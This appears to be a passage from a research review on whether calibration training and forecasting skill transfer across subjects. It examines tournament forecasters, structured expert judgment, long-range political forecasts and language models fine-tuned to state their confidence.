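The first-year modules took about 45 minutes, and no module was designed to take more than an hour. The probability module taught people to start with a set of similar past events (a comparison class) and find how often the outcome had occurred among them (the base rate). It also advised them to average several estimates, use statistical models where possible, extrapolate trends with care and watch for common biases. The training covered how to update a forecast in proportion to the strength of new evidence.

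In September 2011, tournament forecasters had to estimate the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on the question than untrained individuals, scoring 1.44 against 1.31, about what constant forecasts of 15% and 19% would have scored. This is weak evidence against the method because it comes from a single surprising event.

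The scenario module taught people to challenge their assumptions and consider best and worst cases. The project combined the two modules in the second year. In the third year, it added lessons on politics, covering the main power players, the norms of institutions, other political perspectives and unexpected events.

The tournament training was mostly about reaching better answers, whereas the Oregon training gave people feedback only on their confidence. There was some overlap. Moore and colleagues describe a quiz in which people stated their confidence and learned how accurate they had been, and the course also warned against both overconfidence and excessive caution. But nobody took the quiz without the rest of the course, which lasted an hour at most, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the quiz contributed.

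### Four years of results

In 2016 the project's researchers published results for all four tournaments. The table gives the average Brier scores for people who worked alone. Always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.50.

| Tournament | Number untrained and trained | Untrained score | Trained score | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 152, 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
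| 2012–13 | 194, 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 116, 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131, 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The first row shows the probability module. Another 113 people took the scenario module, which improved scores by 11%. All four gains were statistically significant.

For the last year, the article's text contradicts this table. In the text, the trained group has an average standardised score of −0.01 and the untrained group −0.08. Lower is better, so these scores would mean that training did harm, yet the same sentence reports a 7% improvement. The researchers almost certainly swapped the labels. In the text, the untrained group also has only 102 people, but a separate breakdown lists 119 untrained newcomers in that year alone, which fits the table's total of 131.

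These comparisons include only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. If training drove away some of the weaker forecasters, it could have seemed to help even if it taught nothing. The first-year result doesn't depend on this restriction, because Mellers and colleagues also found a clear benefit when they included nearly all of the 1,593 people assigned to the conditions they compared. In the second year, the untrained group included some people who had taken the scenario module the year before, which would have made the benefit of training look smaller.

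### Which lessons went with accuracy

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used to explain a forecast. Their forecasts had an average score of 0.17 when the explanation used a comparison class, 0.26 when it relied on a mathematical or statistical model, and 0.37 when it named no principle. Untrained people's forecasts averaged 0.49.

When the researchers analysed all ten principles together, only using comparison classes was associated with significantly better scores. Considering other political perspectives and writing post-mortems (reviews of earlier forecasts) were associated with worse scores. The researchers suggest that post-mortems look harmful because people usually write them after a forecast has gone wrong.

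After setting aside those two principles, the researchers found that the remaining principles about probability correlated with accuracy, while those about politics did not. This matters for transfer because someone could use a comparison class in medicine or engineering, where knowing the norms of the UN Security Council would help little. But the forecasters chose which principles to use, so those who looked for comparison classes may already have been the better forecasters. The researchers also treated each explanation as independent, even when one person had written many.

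### Experience and repeated forecasts

A year of scored forecasting had no measurable benefit by itself. Untrained people made an average of 87 forecasts in the first year, but those who returned for the second year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, returning untrained people scored 0.36 and newcomers scored 0.33 (lower is better).

Moore and colleagues likewise found that people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. They report in their results that calibration improved from the beginning of a tournament year to the end, but write in their discussion of the study's limits that they found no such improvement.

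The lack of progress counts against the idea that weather forecasters are well calibrated because they get prompt feedback. But tournament feedback was slower, since the average question took almost four months to close. It was also less informative than the Oregon graphs, because a forecaster who gets a Brier score of 0.39 can't tell from it whether to state higher or lower probabilities.

Making several forecasts on the same question was associated with higher accuracy. The project's researchers call this "targeted practice", but it need not involve learning a skill. Someone who returns to a question a month later can use the extra month of news to improve their average daily score. Trained people made more forecasts per question than untrained people in every year, most clearly in the third, when they averaged 4.27 against 1.90.

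Training may have helped partly by getting people to revisit their questions and make more forecasts. In the first year, the researchers attributed 0.02 of a standardised gain of about 0.12 to these extra forecasts. They found a similar contribution in the third year but no significant one in the second or fourth. A later analysis by the project's researchers found that training also helped by changing the size of people's revisions, and that frequent, small revisions were a reliable sign of skill.

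Extra revisions don't explain all of the benefit of training. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they allowed for when people made their first forecast and how often they revised it. In the first year, among people who worked alone, those with probability training did better in the first week of a question, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.44 for untrained people (lower is better).

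### Calibration or discrimination

Moore and colleagues compared people's confidence in the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred.

| Group | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

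Training halved overconfidence among people who worked alone. About two-thirds of the change came from lower confidence and the rest from better accuracy. The reduction in teams was similar in size but not statistically significant. Across all groups, the remaining overconfidence was 3% according to the paper's abstract, but about 2 points according to the main results, where average confidence was 65.4% and accuracy was 63.3%.

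Forecasters were most overconfident when they claimed to be certain. Their 100% forecasts came true 84% of the time, while their 95% forecasts came true 90% of the time. Many of the mistakes were early forecasts that people never revised. Mellers and colleagues found that 100% forecasts made in the first fifth of a question's open period came true only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth.

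Lower overconfidence explains little of the improvement in Brier scores. If every forecast on a yes-or-no question were overconfident by the group's average, reducing that average from 4.3 points to 2.0 would improve the score by only about 0.003, whereas the yearly gains were between 0.02 and 0.05. Calibration may have contributed more than this estimate, because the gap between confidence and accuracy varied across confidence levels, but most of the gain probably came from better discrimination.

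The separate tests by Mellers and colleagues fit this. Training clearly improved discrimination in both of the first two years (p < .001). The evidence that it improved calibration was weaker, with p = .04 in the first year. For the second year, they report p < .05, but their test statistic of 3.78 is just short of the usual cutoff of about 3.85 for a sample of that size.

A bias shift leaves discrimination unchanged, so it could not have produced this result. The result also complicates a common hypothesis in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* that calibration training mainly helps calibration and subject knowledge mainly helps discrimination. The tournament training improved discrimination without teaching people much about particular questions. It could do so because it taught them where to look for evidence and how to use it.

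Karimi Motahhar and Gruca (2021), in *How does training reduce miscalibration?*, analysed only initial forecasts from the first year to remove the effect of revisions. They estimated a slope relating forecasts to outcomes, which is 1 when forecasts are as extreme as they should be and lower when they are too extreme. The slope was 0.54 for 170 untrained people and about 1.19 for 137 trained ones. The estimated difference of 0.65 is large, but its standard error is 0.39, and they call it marginal. They found no clear effect of training on people's general tendency to overestimate the chance of an event.

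Training may also have made forecasts less random. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates systematic error and useful information from noise, which is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. For example, two people who have read the same news might say 30% and 60%. If both first look up how often such events occur, their answers should be closer together. Reducing this noise would improve discrimination even if nobody learned anything new about the event.

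Before the paper appeared, the business blog Commoncog quoted Satopää as saying that training had reduced noise but not bias. In this model, bias means overestimating or underestimating the probability of events overall. This differs from overconfidence, so the finding is compatible with the drop in overconfidence that Moore and colleagues measured.

### The case for a general skill

The tournaments are better evidence for a general method than for a general sense of one's own uncertainty. The questions covered elections, wars, missile tests, bond yields and the choice of a pope, and no forecaster could have been an expert on all of them. Forecasters took the training before they saw most of the questions, and its benefit lasted eight to ten months. Calibration gained by memorising facts about one country would not have lasted across such varied questions.

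Forecasting skill also seems to depend partly on the person. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who forecast 199 events over two years, and found that their skill was consistent over time. Moore and colleagues found that forecasters who rated themselves as experts on a question were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated on it.

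Tournament forecasters also adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than the people in Oregon did. Moore and colleagues report average confidence of 59.0% and accuracy of 57.0% in the first month of the first year, and 76.4% and 76.1% in the last month of the third year. Confidence rose by 17 points and accuracy by 19, so the sensitivity ratio was about .9. The ratio was .37 for Oregon's untrained group and .60 for its researchers.

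The comparison is rough because the two months had different questions and partly different forecasters. Sensitivity was also easier to achieve in the tournament, where people could look things up and an approaching deadline often made the answer more obvious, whereas the Oregon participants had only their memories. There is also little reason to credit the training, since even untrained people working alone were overconfident by only about 4 points.

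### The case for a narrower skill

All of these questions were in one broad field, world politics and economics. Forecasters always gave probabilities for a fixed list of outcomes, and most questions closed within a year. The project's researchers write that they designed the training to win this particular tournament. The people they recruited were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and often spent several hours a week on their forecasts.

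The tournaments did not measure whether training transfers between fields, because no group trained on political questions and then forecast in another field. A comparison class helps when forecasters can find enough similar cases and count the outcomes. Such records exist for elections and missile tests, but not for many questions about a new technology or an unfamiliar disease.

The questions were also hard enough that lowering confidence nearly always helped. Average confidence exceeded accuracy throughout the life of a question, so the tournament could not have revealed the harm that the Canadian analysts suffered when they were already underconfident. The gain in discrimination shows that the training did more than lower confidence, but it is unknown whether the gain in calibration would hold on easier questions.

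The safer conclusion about calibration is therefore the narrower one, that people learned a way of estimating that worked on many subjects within one field. There are good reasons to expect the method to work in other fields if useful base rates exist there. But a person can use it in medicine and still misjudge how far to trust the result.

### Later tests on other tasks

The nearest thing to a test in another field is *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017). It reports two surveys of reasoning problems given to "superforecasters", ordinary tournament forecasters and Pennsylvania undergraduates. The superforecasters were the top 2% of each year's forecasters, whom the project grouped into elite teams.

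In one problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Most positive results come from the much larger healthy group, so a woman who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of having cancer.

| Problem | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer after a positive test | 40% right | 18% right | 11% right |
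| Chance of HIV after a positive test | 78% right | 49% right | 44% right |
| Choosing the more informative medical test | 77% right | 63% right | 54% right |

Superforecasters were best or tied for best on every kind of task. Their advantage on probability problems came from solving more of them. When they got one wrong, their errors were generally as large as other people's.

These results suggest that good forecasters reason well about probabilities outside politics, but aren't evidence that training transferred. The project had selected the superforecasters for their accuracy, and they had also worked in stimulating teams. The ordinary forecasters in the surveys had worked alone and had no training, so the groups differed in several ways. The surveys also didn't measure calibration, because nobody stated how confident they were in their answers. A much more direct test would have been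 to give medical questions to the project's randomly assigned trained and untrained groups and ask how confident they were in their answers.

Superforecasters later entered a tournament on threats to humanity, which included some questions that closed within about three years. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about as well as subject experts on 38 such questions, and that both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than others did. Despite their record in politics, they shared in a large error about a field that was changing unusually fast.

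## Experts scored on known answers and trusted on unknown ones

Governments sometimes need estimates of things that nobody can measure in time, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, or whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie. Since the late 1980s, analysts have put such questions to experts using the classical model, a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. The analyst first asks the experts seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or soon will. The experts who do best on these then get the most weight on the questions of interest.

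*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) counts 45 commissioned studies up to 2006 and analyses another 33 from then until March 2015. The later studies covered subjects such as volcanoes, infections, air traffic control and surgery, and their clients included the British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### How scores become weights

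For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, 50% below the middle one and 95% below the highest. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2016) describes how the analyst scores the answers.

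The calibration score compares those percentages (p) with the shares of true values that actually fell in each interval (s), over N seed questions:

D = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s ÷ p) over the four intervals

D is zero if the shares match exactly, and grows as they differ more. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that the expert's errors are very unlikely to be due to chance.

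The information score is higher for narrower ranges, whether or not the expert was right. The analyst gives each question a scale that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, with a margin at both ends. If an interval has probability p and takes up a share b of the scale, the score is the sum of p × ln(p ÷ b) over the intervals, averaged over the questions.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, each expert gives the same range for every question, with 50 in the middle.

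| Expert | 90% range | True values in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 to 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 61% |
| B | 40 to 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 38% |
| C | 45 to 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 1% |

For expert B, D is 20 × (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 0.67), or 6.2, and a calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 10% of the time. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because six of the ten true values fell outside them. Calibration usually affects the weights much more than narrowness does. In the 33 later studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

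The analyst also drops everyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, choosing the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Suppose this removes only expert C, leaving A with 62% of the weight and B with 38%. If the answers of A, B and C to a question of interest imply chances of 20%, 50% and 90% that carp numbers will pass some level, the weighted forecast is 31%. A simple average of all three would be 53%.

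With only ten questions, the calibration score can reveal gross overconfidence but not small differences between good judges. An expert whose ranges contained nine of the ten true values, as they should, would score 0.68, lower than the 0.83 expert A got for eight. Gross overconfidence is common, though. In Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies had acceptable calibration scores.

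### Choosing judges instead of training them

The classical model is a way of selecting experts. Cooke writes that expert learning is not a goal, and that the client wants experts who don't need to learn from the exercise. The model's results therefore bear on whether people who are better calibrated than their colleagues on one set of questions stay better calibrated on another. That is a different question from whether calibration training transfers, because differences between experts could persist even if training never transferred, or disappear if training worked and brought everyone to the same level.

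Seed questions are meant to come from the experts' own field, as Cooke (2013) explains in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*. General-knowledge questions would be much easier to find, but the eyewitness and Adelaide experiments suggest that they would be a poor basis for weighting experts, because people's results on trivia did not predict their results on other subjects well.

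In the Lake Erie study, 11 experts answered 15 seed questions. Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, found that the weighted combination was better calibrated and more informative than a simple average. Although the seed questions came from the same field as the carp forecasts, they were about quantities somebody had already measured, and nobody had seen carp established in Lake Erie. An expert could know the existing measurements well and still be too sure about a new situation.

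### Testing the weights on held-back questions

Scoring the weighted forecast on the same seed questions that set its weights gives it an unfair advantage. The best test would use the questions of interest, but their answers rarely become known. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the forecast on the rest.

Robert Clemen first raised the issue, in 2008. As Colson and Cooke recount, Clemen held back one question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but the advantage was no longer significant when they extended it to 40.

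Cooke replied that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If a researcher removes one tail and tries to predict it from the remaining tosses, those tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. Removing a head lowers the combined chance of heads in the same way. Over ten tosses, the combined forecast would look about 100 times less likely to be right than it should. This is a fair objection to the method, but it doesn't show that performance weights work.

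Justin Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) instead tried every way of dividing the seed questions in 62 studies. Performance weights did better in 45 of them. The performance-weighted median was also closer to the true value in 74% of about 75 million predictions. This is useful support because the weights are set without regard to closeness.

Colson and Cooke applied Eggstaff's code, with some errors corrected, to the 33 later studies. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When 80% of the questions set the weights, performance weights did better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would have a probability of 0.001. Averaging over every size of split reduced the count to 23 (p = .018). After Colson and Cooke removed overlapping and artificially divided studies from Eggstaff's set, performance weights did better in 54 of 73 studies.

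The performance-weighted forecast wins on the product of calibration and information. With 80% of the questions setting the weights, its calibration score was only about 75% as high as that of the equally weighted forecast, but it had about twice as much information. Averaging experts who disagree produces a wide range, which usually contains the truth. Performance weighting makes the range much narrower and modestly reduces calibration. A client who needs usable estimates may welcome that, but choosing experts for their past calibration did not make the combined forecast better calibrated on new questions.

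Some of the p-values are probably too small, since they treat the 33 studies as independent, though six were about grants to enrol children in health insurance. Cooke also invented the method being tested, and researchers who wrote their own code sometimes got different results. Performance weights also did badly in some studies, which the average doesn't show. In a study of surgical procedures with eight experts and ten seed questions, they easily beat equal weights on the questions used to set them, but scored less than half as well on held-back ones. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts might use equal weights in such cases.

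The held-back questions are also seed questions. The same analyst chose them from the same field, and each had an answer that could be looked up. The tests show that scores on some checkable questions help predict performance on others like them. To trust the experts on the questions of interest, a client has to assume that those questions are similar too. Anyone who relied on an AI system's confidence after testing it only on known answers would have to make the same assumption.

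### Political forecasts that took 25 years to check

Another approach is to wait until the answers are known and then score the old forecasts. Few are suitable, because many were too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has reviewed long-range forecasting, notes that the information needed to check even a precise one may no longer exist. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines a rare exception. Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, and the answers were known by 2022.

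The table shows average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. "Experts" had studied the topic professionally, and the others were well-educated generalists. The base-rate column shows the score for always forecasting the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and period | Experts | Others | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | .02 | .03 | .02 |
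| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | .03 | .06 | .09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | .05 | .08 | .10 |
| Borders, 5 years | .06 | .06 | .09 |
| Borders, 10 years | .07 | .07 | .11 |
| Borders, 25 years | .15 | .15 | .17 |

Proliferation experts did better than generalists even on forecasts 25 years ahead, while experts on borders had no advantage at any range. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, reports that the experts' AUC for nuclear weapons fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The paper accepts the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that proliferation has more regular causes, since a country needs certain technology and a motive, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the results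 were known. A client in 1997 would have had the same grounds for trusting both kinds of expert.

Calibration looks excellent on both topics, but much of the forecasting was easy, because 65% of all the forecasts were zero and most of the countries never changed. The calibration term of the Brier score was .002 or .003 for every group, which implies a typical gap of about 5 percentage points between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Forecasts above 50% were a harder test. For nuclear weapons, the event happened after 77% of such forecasts by experts and 55% of those by generalists. For borders, the figures were 76% and 73%.

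The average errors also went in opposite directions. At 25 years, the forecasts were 6 points too high for nuclear weapons and 3 points too low for borders. Lowering all the forecasts would have improved those for nuclear weapons but worsened those for borders.

The sample of events was tiny, as only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea). On average, the experts had given them chances of 71% to 75% over 25 years, compared with 51% to 54% from the generalists. The experts also gave Iran a 52% chance, but it did not declare itself a nuclear power. Tetlock and colleagues also note that the forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to choose from a scale with nothing between zero and 10%. The researchers had also deliberately picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. The study shows that some people can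 forecast some things 25 years ahead, but not how common such subjects are.

### Nuclear war by 2097

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These forecasts cover both periods that have ended and periods that haven't, so they approximate the move from checkable to uncheckable questions.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
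| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts scored better over the first 25 years, but that is weak evidence of skill. There was no nuclear war, so the lowest forecast scored best, and a forecast of zero would have been perfect. If a war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, .85 against .73. We can't tell from a single outcome whether the true risk was 5% or almost zero.

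The two groups gave nearly the same answers for 50 and 100 years ahead, so even a convincing record for the experts would not have helped with those forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who was more skilled can't reduce the uncertainty about those dates.

The near agreement over a century is odd. If the risk is constant, the chance of at least one war over four periods of 25 years is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, where p is the chance in one period. By this formula, the experts' average of 11% for 25 years implies 37% for a century, close to the 40% they gave. The others' average of 18% implies 55%, well above their 42%. People may have expected the risk to change, but most forecasters also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods on the other topics. Someone can be calibrated over 5 years and still go wrong over 100 because of a mistake in reasoning that a 5-year test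 would barely detect.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to threats to human survival, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Later that year, from June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock works, ran a tournament on such threats. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered up to 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about dates as far ahead as 2100.

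The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed its views much after four months of discussion, even with incentives to share the best arguments. An obvious way to decide between them was to see who did better on the early questions.

Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, so those results don't show which group's long-run forecasts to trust. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also compares each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

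This test shows only whether people who were accurate on short-run questions favoured one view. Whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy can't be measured until much later. If the accurate people had strongly favoured one view, that would have been some reason to take it more seriously, though accurate people can share a mistake.

The lack of a link between skill and beliefs about risk is weak evidence too. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, so they did little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. Scores this noisy could hide a real link.

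The groups did differ on the AI questions, where the experts were more accurate. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. These results don't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about the danger from AI, because a person can be right about the speed of progress and wrong about whether it leads to disaster. The four results also amount to much less than four independent tests, since all four favored forecasters who expected AI to improve quickly.

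A near-term question can favour one side only if the two sides expect different answers. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

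One question from the original tournament shows how hard this is. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability superforecasters did. If he doesn't, superforecasters will have given that outcome only about 1.09 times the probability experts did (99% against 91%), and the two groups will be almost as far apart as before.

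## Language models fine-tuned to state their confidence

Researchers can give language models the kind of transfer test that the human studies mostly lacked. They can train a model on thousands of questions, hold back whole subjects, and then score it in easier and harder fields. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a desired behaviour.

In an early study, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question. They trained it to give its own success rate on that type of question. If it got 19% of a certain kind of subtraction right, every training example of that kind gave 19% as the confidence.

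GPT-3 was fine-tuned to state its confidence using only addition, subtraction and similar tasks. One test used questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. These were much easier for it, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% in training, and it was underconfident on them, with an average gap of 16 points between confidence and accuracy. Always stating the one confidence level that best suited the training questions would have produced a gap of 31 points, so the model had adjusted to the easier questions, but only about halfway. On multiplication and division, which were about as hard as the training questions, the fixed confidence level had a smaller gap than the model (9 points against 19).

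### From agreement to a stated probability

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights. The training had four steps and used three sets of questions: MMLU-PRO (college-level questions, most with ten options), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (trivia with short answers).

1. The model answers each question ten times, with some randomness, so that its answers can differ.
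2. The researchers find the most common answer and the share of the ten that agree with it. For trivia, they first group answers that mean the same thing.
3. They check how often the most common answer was right across all questions in the set with that level of agreement. On MMLU-PRO, eight matching answers out of ten might go with an accuracy of only 35%.
4. They train the model to give the most common answer along with that percentage, plus or minus a random amount of up to 5 points.

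The random amount is there because ten samples allow only a few levels of agreement. Without it, the trained model's confidence clustered around a few values.

The training examples use the most common answer even when it is wrong, so they teach the model almost nothing about the subjects. Its accuracy barely changed in most tests. Similarly, people in the Oregon experiments never learned which answers were right. The design also resembles the theory that people feel sure when the answers that come to mind agree.

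### Results in trained and new fields

The new questions came from TruthfulQA (two options, one of them a common misconception), MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on all three training sets together.

| Questions | Share right after training | ECE before, after | AUC before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO (trained) | 33% | 0.61, 0.04 | 0.52, 0.67 |
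| GSM8K (trained) | 20% | 0.75, 0.06 | 0.53, 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (trained) | 48% | 0.42, 0.08 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 78% | 0.10, 0.18 | 0.67, 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 68% | 0.23, 0.18 | 0.71, 0.75 |
| LegalBench (new) | 62% | 0.33, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.63 |

In the trained fields, almost all of the calibration error disappeared. When the model trained on mathematics alone, its error there fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Calibration improved much less in new fields and got worse on TruthfulQA. Discrimination improved in all three new fields, although the gain in law was not statistically significant.

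The fall on mathematics looks larger than it would on an ordinary mix of problems because Steyvers and colleagues made hard questions more common in the test. The model's most common answer was right on 46% of the full GSM8K set but only 23% of the test questions. A model that always gave 95% confidence would have a calibration error of about 0.5 on the full set and more than 0.7 on the test questions.

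Medicine and law were also not entirely new to the model, because MMLU-PRO covers 14 subjects, including law and health. The tests show that calibration carried over to new question sets with a different style, which is a weaker result than transfer to a subject the model had never trained on.

### Which way the TruthfulQA error ran

GPT-4.1-mini and Llama almost certainly became underconfident on TruthfulQA after training. An ECE doesn't show whether a model was too confident or too cautious, but average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. The trained GPT-4.1-mini got 78% of the questions right with an ECE of 0.18, so its average confidence was between 60% and 96%. An average near 96% would mean that training had raised its confidence, yet training had cut its confidence sharply in the trained fields. The evidence for Llama is stronger, because its ECE rose from 0.08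 to 0.18 with 82% of answers right. If overconfidence explained all of that error, Llama would have had to state 100% confidence on every question.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1-mini was overconfident and stated nearly the same confidence whatever the question. Adding its ECE to its accuracy gives an average confidence of 90% to 96% on all six sets, although its accuracy ranged from 21% to 81%. On TruthfulQA it was only about 10 points too confident. If its average confidence fell to about 60% after fine-tuning, it dropped by some 30 points, three times the original error. As with the Canadian analysts, a drop of more than twice the original overconfidence makes calibration worse. In medicine and law, the model started out 23 and 33 points too confident, so a large drop could still help.

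But the change was more than a bias shift. The model had answered about a third of its training questions correctly. If it had learned to state 34% confidence every time, its error on TruthfulQA would have been 0.44 instead of 0.18. The ECE limits also give a minimum for the sensitivity ratio, the Oregon follow-up's measure of how far confidence rises with accuracy. Average confidence was at most 26% on mathematics and at least 60% on TruthfulQA, while accuracy rose from 20% to 78%. The ratio was therefore at least about .6, compared with roughly zero before training. Like GPT-3 in 2022, the model raised its confidence on the new, easier questions, but by too little.

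The number of answer options may have added to the underconfidence. The model had trained on questions where a guess is almost always wrong, but a random guess on TruthfulQA is right half the time.

The ordinary ECE on TruthfulQA rose, but the error fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, by a second measure reported in an appendix to the first version of the paper, posted in October 2025. This second measure appears to give every confidence group equal weight, however few answers the group contains. The ordinary ECE matters more to a user who sees mostly typical answers.

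The gain in discrimination is useful even where calibration got worse. A revised version of the paper estimates how much knowing the stated confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The reduction rose from 8% to 19% on TruthfulQA, from 10% to 13% in medicine and from 1% to 7% in law. Someone with a few hundred scored TruthfulQA questions could correct the model's stated confidence and keep the better discrimination.

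### Training on one subject at a time

Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini on one set and tested it on the other two. This is a cleaner test of transfer between fields, because grade-school mathematics has little in common with trivia.

| Trained on | Tested on | Share right after training | ECE before, after | AUC before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | College-level questions | 26% | 0.61, 0.08 | 0.52, 0.62 |
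| Mathematics | Trivia | 51% | 0.41, 0.10 | 0.75, 0.71 |
| College-level questions | Mathematics | 19% | 0.75, 0.16 | 0.53, 0.61 |
| College-level questions | Trivia | 49% | 0.41, 0.04 | 0.75, 0.78 |
| Trivia | College-level questions | 26% | 0.61, 0.20 | 0.53, 0.55 |
| Trivia | Mathematics | 6% | 0.75, 0.38 | 0.53, 0.63 |

Calibration error fell in all six tests, but the untrained model was so overconfident on these sets that almost any reduction in confidence would have lowered the error. Discrimination changed less consistently, and on trivia it fell slightly after training on mathematics.

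The two models trained on the hardest question sets did well on trivia. The one trained on mathematics got only about a fifth of its training questions right, yet it must have averaged at least 41% confidence on trivia, where it got half right. It had learned something that made it more confident on easier questions.

Training on trivia produced a pattern closer to a bias shift. If the remaining errors were overconfidence, the model's confidence averaged about 45% on both harder sets, close to its success rate on trivia. This training also reduced its accuracy in mathematics from 21% to 6%, without a matching drop in confidence. The model adjusted better to easier questions than to harder ones, though six tests of one model are too few to establish a rule.

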